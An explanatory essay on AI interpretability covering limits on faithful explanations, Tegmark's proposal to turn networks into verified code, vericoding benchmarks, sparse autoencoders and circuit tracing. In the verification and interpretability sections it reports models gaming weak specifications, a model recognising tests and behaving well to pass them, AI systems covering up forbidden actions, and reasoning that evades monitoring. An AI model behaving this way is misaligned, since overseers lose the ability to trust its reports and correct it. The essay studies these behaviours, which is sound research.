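−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The first term is the surprisal of that answer, which is zero if the model gave it a probability of one, one bit at a half, and about ten bits at one in a thousand. The explanation e has |e| characters, and each takes up to L bits (seven for plain English text). C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every model and every question. Averaging both sides over an environment's questions and answers gives a statement about the whole environment.

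The surprisal of the answer y under the model, plus the length of the explanation, must be at least the complexity of y, apart from a small logarithmic term and a constant. The proof turns the explanation into a program. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method then assigns short codes to likely answers. The code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, which is its surprisal. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, and that program can't be shorter than the shortest one that does so, whose length is the complexity of y. The logarithmic term covers marking where the explanation ends, and the constant covers the decoder and the program that interprets the explanation.

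Suzuki and Wang think complete faithfulness is the condition people should usually give up, because complex environments are unavoidable and people want both good performance and readable explanations. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Where some loss of performance is acceptable, a simpler substitute model may allow a completely faithful explanation. They treat their theorem as a reason to develop partial explanations, which it does not rule out.

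### One question or a million

For a single question, the inequality is weak. A program can always print the answer, so C(y|x) is never much more than the answer's length. For a yes/no question, that length is one bit, which is negligible next to the constant. For a 300-word answer, it is at most about 12,000 bits, so the inequality could at most require an explanation about as long as the answer, which anyone who can read the answer could also read.

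Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest explanation it needs for any one question, again up to a constant. This raises the requirement only to the length of the longest answer. In their appendix, they show that the complexity of the environment can be arbitrarily large, but their example is a world with one question and one very long, patternless answer. A complete explanation of a model that recites such an answer naturally has to contain it.

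The result becomes much stronger if a whole batch of questions counts as one. The model's surprise adds up over the batch, and the right-hand side becomes the complexity of all the answers together. But the explanation of the model counts only once, however many questions there are:

total surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of all the answers, approximately

The answers to all 1,048,576 questions about the random function of twenty bits have a combined complexity of about 1,048,576 bits. A model that gives every right answer a probability of 1 has zero surprise, so its explanation needs about a million bits. If the explanation has only 1,000 bits, the model's average surprise must be at least 0.999 bits per question, while guessing by coin toss gives exactly 1. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a 1,000-bit explanation could match only 52 per cent of the answers.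 For the majority function, one line produces every answer, so the required explanation stays short however many questions are included.

Suzuki and Wang don't make this argument, but their appendix defines functions of several inputs by treating a list of inputs as a single input, and it treats outputs the same way. Their theorem therefore applies to a batch without modification, with a small fixed addition for the instruction to work through the list.

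Suppose that a language model can reliably reproduce a million unrelated facts, and that each takes 20 bits to specify. A completely faithful explanation of the model then needs at least 20 million bits, or about half a million words. Reading it would take 36 hours at 238 words a minute, the average speed that Suzuki and Wang cite. That is too long to hold in mind, but reference books of that length are useful because people look up only the entries they need. An explanation that described how the model retrieves facts, but left out the facts themselves, would not be completely faithful, but it might be just what a researcher wanted.

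At the other extreme, the weights are already a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with seven billion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night reads about 4 billion bits a year, so reading all the weights would take 14 years. Nobody knows how much shorter the shortest faithful explanation would be.

The paper acknowledges that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment. Its evidence that language is complex is that programs could not write good text before large models. Like Cheng's argument from expert systems, this does not rule out short programs that nobody has thought of yet.

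### Short explanations that nobody can understand

Suzuki and Wang call shortness necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Rao, less carefully, equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function.

The game-playing program AlphaZero shows why that is a mistake. Finzi and colleagues point out that it learned without human data, from the rules of the game and a training algorithm, both simple to describe. The trained network is large and plays better than any human. Yet a short program could reproduce every move it makes by rerunning the training with the same random numbers and then playing. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, and the complexity gap theorem does not rule out a short and perfect explanation. But that explanation is the training program, from which a chess player would learn nothing about why a move was good.

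Sometimes a longer description is easier to use. The few simple rules of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, describe everything that happens on its grid. But someone who can't compute every step will predict the grid better if they also have a catalogue of the shapes that form and how they move and collide. The catalogue makes the description longer, and someone with unlimited computing power wouldn't need it.

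A short explanation may also exist that no one can find. Suppose someone fills in the twenty-bit table by encrypting the numbers from 1 to 1,048,576 with a secret key and keeping one bit of each result. The cipher and the key make a short program for the whole table. Without the key, if the cipher is sound, no feasible amount of computing would distinguish the table from coin tosses. In such cases, people could explain less than the theorems allow. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They take the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, and count only the length of that program. Encrypted data then count as almost pure noise. Epiplexity is closer to a real observer's situation, but it still measures program length.

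The necessary length of an explanation also depends on the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides this length into what it takes to describe how a model's parts fit together, which is the same for everyone, and what it takes to interpret each part, which depends on the reader. A mathematician needs only a sentence to learn that a small network does clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms, while another reader might need a chapter first. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, the fixed program that interprets the explanation includes this background knowledge, so the constant c includes its length. The more the reader already knows, the larger c is and the shorter a completely faithful explanation can be.

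## Can what a network has learned be moved into readable code? Tegmark's proposal

The mathematical limits don't rule out short programs that do the same job as a trained network, but they don't show how to find them. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes using AI to find them. People would train a neural network on a task, have an AI system rewrite what the network learned as ordinary software, and then run the software instead of the network.

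### From intelligible intelligence to provable safety

The idea goes back at least to July 2018, when Tegmark gave a talk called "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence" at the AI conference IJCAI. In *Max Tegmark*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which he leads, he writes that the best chance of beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in all areas) involves "replacing black-box neural networks by intelligible intelligence".

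Tegmark makes the argument most fully in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), written with Steve Omohundro, a researcher who had separately proposed provable safety. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets an exact specification of what it must do. Secure hardware would run only this kind of code.

That December, in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark (2023) presented a first demonstration in which software had extracted a method of addition from a small network. In a later FAR.AI talk with the same title, he went further and asked developers not to deploy their most powerful future networks at all, but to use them only to discover algorithms and knowledge. The later talk probably dates from the end of 2025, because he describes a paper from that September as very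 recent.

### Why replacement might cost nothing

Weinberger, Cheng and Wolfram all expect readable rules to lose something that makes learned models useful. Tegmark and Omohundro disagree, for the following reasons:

1. Neural networks owe their power to being differentiable, which means that a small change to a weight produces a small, calculable change in the output.
2. This helps only while the network is learning. Once training ends, the network is just one way of doing a large amount of arithmetic in parallel.
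3. Other software can do parallel arithmetic about as efficiently on the same machines.
4. So swapping a trained network for verified software that replicates what it does should not reduce performance.

The three-neuron lending network illustrates the first premise. For the applicant with three late payments, raising neuron A's first weight from 1.7 to 1.71 raises the output by 0.0066. A training algorithm can calculate the effect of every weight this way and move each one in the direction that reduces the error. This method doesn't work on program text, because changing one character usually breaks the program or makes it do something unrelated. There are also about 10¹⁹⁸ possible hundred-character texts, too many to try one by one.

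The first two premises seem right, but the word "replicates" is ambiguous. In one sense the replacement always exists, because the weights and the code that runs them are already a program. But Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace networks because, they concede, the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy" for easy formal verification. They need a second program with the same abilities and a cleaner structure, and the ease of training networks is no evidence that one exists. Such a program exists for Wolfram's 50-step problem but not for a table of coin tosses.

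It's also unclear how much of the replacement people could read. The 2018 title referred to intelligibility, but the later proposal mostly offers proof. Tegmark expects both the code and the proof to be too long for people to read, so a person would read the specification and trust a proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The verified program could still be as hard to follow as the network it replaced, and people would know for certain only that it had the properties they asked for.

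Tegmark and Omohundro think proof is the only guaranteed way to control AGI. They appeal to Gödel's *completeness* theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable enough adversary might find that sequence. The argument is valid, but even when a system is safe, the proof may be too long for anyone ever to find. In the worst case, it lists every state the machine can reach, and a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ of them.

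### How MIPS turns a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get the code. An AI system could write down what it knows, as a physicist does with the laws of motion, or a second AI system could examine the first one's weights and work out the algorithm. They call the second way artificial neuroscience.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried the second way in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, trains a small network on a task, such as adding two binary numbers, and then converts the network into a Python program without human help.

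The networks are recurrent, which means they read a list one item at a time and carry a few activations, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.

MIPS then tidies the weights. Many sets of weights produce identical behaviour, because a network can stretch or rotate its hidden state in one place and undo the change in another, and training arrives at one of these sets more or less at random. MIPS converts the network to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the extracted program then stores five numbers and adds them up, whereas without tidying it contains constants such as 198 and 483.

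Next, MIPS runs the network on many examples and records the hidden states. For binary addition, the 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the labelling that leads to the shortest program. One bit turns out to be the digit to write down and the other the digit to carry. It makes sense that there are four clusters, because a column in binary addition contains at most three ones (one from each number and one carried over):

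| Ones in the column, including the carry | Output bit | New carry bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A lookup table now describes the whole network, giving the next state for each current state and each pair of digits. In the last step, MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table. If c and d are the two digits in a column and b is the carry from the previous one, it finds:

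output bit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry bit = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and otherwise 0

The chain of XORs gives 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts from the right. The first column has two ones, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The second has a one and the carry, so it does the same. The third has only the carry, so it writes 1. The answer is 100, which is 4.

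The network learned this method, the same one children learn at school, without being given it. Working by hand for this step, Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers outside the test data.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was given one pair of example lists and three tries per task. It solved 30 tasks and missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from early 2024, so it doesn't show what current language models can do. Even then, Michaud and colleagues warned that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, because language models can write programs far beyond these tasks.

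The networks learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so the score measures only extraction, which failed almost half the time. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in base 3. It can also miss very short programs. It failed to extract one that reports whether zeros or ones are more common in a list, which takes one line of code, because the network had stored what it needed as a continuous quantity and MIPS is designed for separate clusters.

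These networks were all small. Sixteen tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. Michaud and colleagues left larger networks, and the transformer design that language models use, to future work. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of much larger models, but this is still far from producing a program that can replace a whole model.

### Vericoding

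AI systems have made much faster progress at writing verified code themselves. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. The paper contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs.

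One of their tasks is binary addition again. The specification requires the output digits to represent the sum of the numbers that the input digits represent. Carrying isn't part of the specification, so the AI system has to come up with it and prove that it works.

They tested nine language models in three languages. Dafny and Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, let programmers attach conditions to their code and hand most of the proving to an automatic solver. Lean usually requires an explicit proof. At least one of the nine models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, which are the figures Tegmark gives in the later talk. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent. On an older set of Dafny problems, where the program already exists and the model only has to get it through the verifier,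 the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a little over a year.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that easy tasks inflated the 2025 results. Its benchmark has matching specifications in all three languages for 77 classical algorithms, many of which require reasoning about a whole data structure at once. The best results were 43 per cent in Dafny, 25 per cent in Verus and 14 per cent in Lean.

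Scores rose quickly after that. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models plan a program and its proof together instead of writing the program first. By August, their best success rates in Lean were 48 per cent on the AlgoVeri problems and 77 per cent on Verina, an easier set. In November, *Eureka* (2026) listed a system called EasyProver at 100 per cent on both, but the systems it compared had different budgets, and some were given ready-made programs to prove correct.

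Proving code correct, in particular, has become cheap. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand competition problems in Rust, and the best model proved only 14 per cent of the supplied solutions correct on its first attempt. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for these problems at a median cost of $1.20 each. The model was allowed up to 40 checked attempts per theorem, but 71 per cent of the proofs passed at the first check.

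Larger programs are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write entire code repositories with many connected parts and prove them correct. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, met 87 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Every agent failed to complete the same ten. The agents had 90 minutes for each repository, and stronger models have come out since.

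Tegmark's prediction that AI would transform formal verification has held up well. But these benchmarks all begin with a specification that defines a correct answer. They don't test whether a model can turn something it does well without a specification, such as translating a poem, into code.

### Verified programs can be slower

The results also complicate the claim that replacement doesn't reduce performance. A slow algorithm is often easier to verify than a fast one. To find a number in a sorted list of a million, a program can check every entry or use binary search, which repeatedly halves the list and needs about 20 comparisons. Li and colleagues point out that checking every entry has a much simpler proof of correctness. On the existing benchmarks, agents sometimes met the specification with programs whose running time grows exponentially, so Li and colleagues added instructions about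 speed to every task.

Ye and colleagues found the same tendency in whole repositories. In five cases, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. It could then prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithm. All five programs were correct because nobody had specified how fast they had to run.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim only that fast verified programs are possible, and none of this refutes that. But it means people must ask for speed explicitly, which may make the proof harder.

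### Who can write a specification for "do no harm"?

The most common objection to the proposal is that nobody knows how to specify what people want most from AI. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, accepts that someone could write a specification for a chess program, since chess has exact rules. But a specification that forbids killing people would have to define "person" and "death" in terms a proof checker could use. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise thinks that a tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified, but that safety is a fuzzy concept and hard to measure precisely even in ordinary software.

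Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people should start with easier problems. They put off "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest securing computers, cryptocurrencies, nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first. It is quite easy, they say, to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That would be a valuable thing to prove. (It would not stop a thief with a stolen password, whose credentials are valid.)

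Another reply is that a useful specification doesn't have to describe the whole task. Nobody can write down exactly what fair lending is, but a lender can require that an extra late payment never improves an applicant's chances, all else being equal. The three-coefficient score meets this requirement and the three-neuron network violates it, so a verifier would have caught the problem before the lender used the network. But someone has to think of the requirement first. "Asthma must not lower the estimated risk of death" is easy to specify, but the people most likely to write it already know about the pneumonia model's mistake.

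Even narrow specifications are often wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. AI systems exploit such flaws. In a thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever a verifier accepted its Dafny program. The verified reward rose from 2 to 58 per cent, partly because the model had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problems, which Tan calls specification hacking. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers, the pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 10 to 31 per cent.

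Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in Dafny, where the verifier accepted 56 per cent of one model's solutions, but only 40 per cent also implemented the algorithm the task had asked for. They also explain how easily a specification can go wrong. If it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, but not to keep the original items, any sorted list will satisfy it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI to help write specifications, with people in charge. So far models are worse at this than at programming. The best model in *VeriContest* wrote correct code from a plain description 98 per cent of the time, but a correct specification only 57 per cent. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But no proof can show that a specification captures what its author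 meant, because that intention isn't part of the formal system.

Mayer also objects that a proof covers only what the formal model includes. A program proven to shut itself down within a day may keep running if it exploits a bug in the operating system and rewrites itself. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to extend the proofs to the operating system, the chips and the sensors that detect tampering. That would close some of the gaps, but engineers would need an accurate formal model of all this equipment and of everything an attacker could do to it. Tan's first attempts on real cryptographic code, from a library that the messaging app Signal uses, gave weak results even without any hardware to model.

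### Does more of a network's knowledge become extractable as it gets smarter?

In the later FAR.AI talk, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, and a superintelligent system would supposedly be very good at it. Tegmark says that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

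The conjecture is about the *share* of a system's knowledge that can be extracted, so testing it requires a definition of the total, which there is no agreed way to measure. If a system's knowledge doubled and the amount it could write down grew by 50 per cent, it would have more extractable knowledge, but this would be a smaller share of the total.

Better vericoding scores only weakly support the conjecture. They show that newer models can write harder programs when someone else has specified the task, which is necessary for the conjecture to be true but not sufficient. A model might become an excellent programmer and still be unable to explain how it recognises sarcasm.

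The evidence from people is mixed. Comparing people with cats supports Tegmark's view, but within a single field, people who know more can't reliably state more. The plant pathologists and the student graders both wrote rules that did worse than models a computer had fitted to examples. Rocketry is a convenient example because physicists had already put most of the subject into equations. Bengio would find it much harder to write a program that recognises his friends.

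On the other hand, an AI system has advantages that people lack. It could run thousands of experiments on a copy of itself, inspect every weight, and test its draft program against its own answers, without having to introspect.

To test the conjecture directly, researchers could take models of differing ability, choose a range of tasks that all of them already do well, and ask each model to write programs that do those tasks without calling any neural network. They would then measure how much of the model's accuracy each program kept on new cases. If the conjecture is right, programs written by stronger models should keep more of it, including on tasks such as translation and object recognition. The vericoding benchmarks do not include a test of this kind.

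Even if the conjecture is true, Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a system may need AGI-level intelligence to convert all its knowledge into code. Developers could then rely on the method only after building the kind of system it was meant to make safe, which some researchers think would be too late. Having a second AI system examine the network might avoid this problem, but the main example of that is still MIPS, which was applied to tiny networks.

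### What if perception and language have no compact program?

A program that could replace a language model might have to be enormous. If the model has memorised a million unrelated facts, for instance, the program has to contain them too.

Tegmark answered in 2023 that the vast majority of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, not algorithms. His group had found a map of the world inside Llama 2, a language model from Meta. If he is right, developers could move the facts into a database, where people can look them up and correct them, and verify only the small remainder. This is a sensible way to deal with the million facts. But Tegmark gave no measurement in his talk of how the parameters divide, and much of what a model knows is not clearly a fact or an algorithm. The sense that a sentence sounds rude, or that a blurred shape is probably a dog, looks more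 like Weinberger's "sets of tiny relationships" than a database entry or a short procedure.

The program's length alone would not rule out the proposal, because nobody has to read the program and the time a simple checker needs grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A verified program of a billion lines would be acceptable if an AI system could produce one.

The greater obstacle is again the specification. Developers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody can say exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. They have only examples, and proving that a program is right about those examples amounts to testing it. MIPS worked from examples too, but people could verify its adder because they already had a definition of addition. A developer could instead require the new program to match the old network on every input, but the proof would then guarantee that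 the program had also copied the network's mistakes.

Tegmark and Omohundro also describe an arrangement that keeps the network. An AI system that nobody understands would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and secure hardware would carry out the action only after checking the proof. For example, a network could fly a drone while a small verified program stopped it from entering the airspace around an airport. Someone would need to specify the forbidden airspace, which is easy, but not how to fly. The network would remain as opaque as before.

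## How much of a large model can researchers already read?

Researchers can read many of the parts inside a large language model and a few of the routes from a question to its answer, but nobody has yet read a whole large model. MIPS turned entire networks into programs, but only tiny networks, so researchers working on large models mostly inspect the trained network as it is.

Reading a model doesn't reduce its performance, but the resulting description can be wrong. Researchers can test the description by substituting it for the part of the model it describes and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. If the description leaves out something the model uses, the model will perform worse.

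Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average surprisal of the token that actually comes next. A loss of 3 bits means the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight. If the loss rises to 3.3 bits when researchers swap in a readable account, that probability has dropped to about one in ten.

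### Why single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts

Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to read first. Some turned out to be easy to read, but others respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. One well-known neuron from early work on image models responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Language models looked even less readable in two 2023 studies that Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In one, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

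The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them. Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own pattern of activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tulips | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results. For a picture of a cat, the total is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and tulips, so later neurons that output zero for negative totals will detect only the cat. If the cat is sitting on a car, the two patterns add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The totals are then 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and −1 for tulips, so the cat and car are still detected, but half as strongly. With all three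 in the picture, the patterns cancel and every total is zero. The concepts can therefore share neurons as long as they rarely appear together.

Larger networks have far more room for this. A thousand neurons can keep at most a thousand patterns completely separate, but they can hold at least 20,000 if any two patterns may overlap by up to 0.2. (In the table, the overlap is 0.5.)

Neuron 2 reacts to both cars and tulips. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to more than one concept even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. For example, two neurons might represent only two concepts, with both neurons positive for one concept, and the first positive and the second negative for the other. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts.

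### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo superposition. It turns the activations at one point in a model into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each feature has a fixed pattern, like a row of the table, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's value. For the cat on the car, it should turn the activations 0.5 and 0.87 into the list 1, 1, 0, meaning a cat, a car and no tulips.

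Nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term favours accuracy and the second favours lists with few active features. Researchers choose λ to set the balance. Afterwards, they look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

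Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how the company moved from studying a small model in October 2023 to studying Claude 3 Sonnet the following May. Anthropic found tens of millions of features in Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Autoencoders never rebuild a model's activations exactly, and the errors make the model's predictions worse. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at a single point with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

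Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones leave out, so the missing part is not only noise. It also reports that the error "shows no signs of going away". The team came to doubt that the error was a useful guide to progress. An autoencoder with no error would be very useful, but it is hard to know what a slightly smaller error allows anyone to do.

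Researchers learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. Contrary to their expectations, a detector built from a few readable features generally handled unfamiliar data no better than an ordinary detector. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. They worked well for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it has learned facts about a particular person.

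Anthropic still uses them in safety investigations, but its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes their drawbacks. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern grammar or the choice of a particular word.

One project averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, someone asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaged features are easier to use, and an AI judge preferred them as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they leave more out. When the judge had to pick out the turn from a set of ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with averaged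 features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features describes what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps in between for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a readable substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then removed the features that hardly mattered.

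Researchers asked the model, for example, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path to the answer ran alongside this two-step route.

The graph described the substitute model, so the researchers checked it against the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

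They also looked at how Claude finished a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Interfering with those features at the line break changed how the second line ended, but interfering at other positions had no effect. They found planned rhymes like this in about half of the poems they examined.

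The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), tested how much performance remains when the readable substitute replaces the original model, in this case a smaller one with eighteen layers. The best substitute predicted the same next token as the original for about half of the prompts.

The graphs for Claude include "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce on a given prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The graphs also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, without explaining them. With both additions, the graph reproduces the model's answer, but only for that prompt.

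Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The cases they published are successes, so we can't assume the Dallas example is typical. But it does show that researchers can sometimes follow several steps of a large model's computation and change the answer as predicted.

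### Why two leading teams changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team was disappointed by the progress, and most existing techniques struggled with what now mattered most, the behaviour of systems that write out long reasoning, use tools and act over many turns.

One technical obstacle is that when researchers remove a part to find out what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. DeepMind's team suspect that networks have some legible structure that explains the main factors in their behaviour, along with "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matter for performance. They think most of the field's successes have come from the legible part. If so, a model is something like the majority function with some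 of its answers flipped, in that a short rule covers most cases.

Their other reason was that partial understanding had turned out to be useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the rate had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, which worked at least as well as using sparse autoencoders and didn't require them to work out how the model recognised a test.

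DeepMind notes that the pattern might itself contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team don't think this happened, but they could be more certain if they understood the mechanism.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, seems to have become quite pessimistic. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team takes a milder position in its own post, where it calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several. A reader replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that insisting on results within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries.

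Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey writes that AI systems had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so there were incidents to investigate. The team also worries that people will learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, researchers will need to study the activations to follow it. Meanwhile, a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce.

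Both teams concluded that they could do more good by aiming for partial understanding, which is partly a judgment about how soon people will need the results. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic also found that its natural language autoencoders worked better than it might have expected. They work like sparse autoencoders, but with a passage of ordinary text in place of the list of features.

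Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried this on three Claude models and found that the text became more informative as training went on. For example, it could reveal a user's occupation when the model had enough context to infer it. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the text exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents given the tool also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

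Training rewards the text only for helping to rebuild the activations, and doesn't directly reward it for being faithful or even readable. The copy of the model that writes the text and the copy that reads it could in principle come to use odd word choices as a private code. Putting the rebuilt activations back into the model wouldn't expose this, because they would be accurate even if the text misled human readers.

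*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the newer approach, adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for similar reasons, but people who use the tool every day can't do that for every passage. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

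Even an accurate translation leaves a lot unexplained. If the text shows that a model suspects it is being tested, people still don't know what raised the suspicion or how it will affect the answer.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an essay that researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because of bad examples and weak tools, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for what they saw. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

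Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things because they lack room, since the small versions should then have mixed them the most.

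*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an image model from 2012. Explanations based on certain combinations of neurons were more complete and easier to understand than those based on single neurons. But AlexNet is older than the design improvements that Cammarata credits, so both findings could be right.

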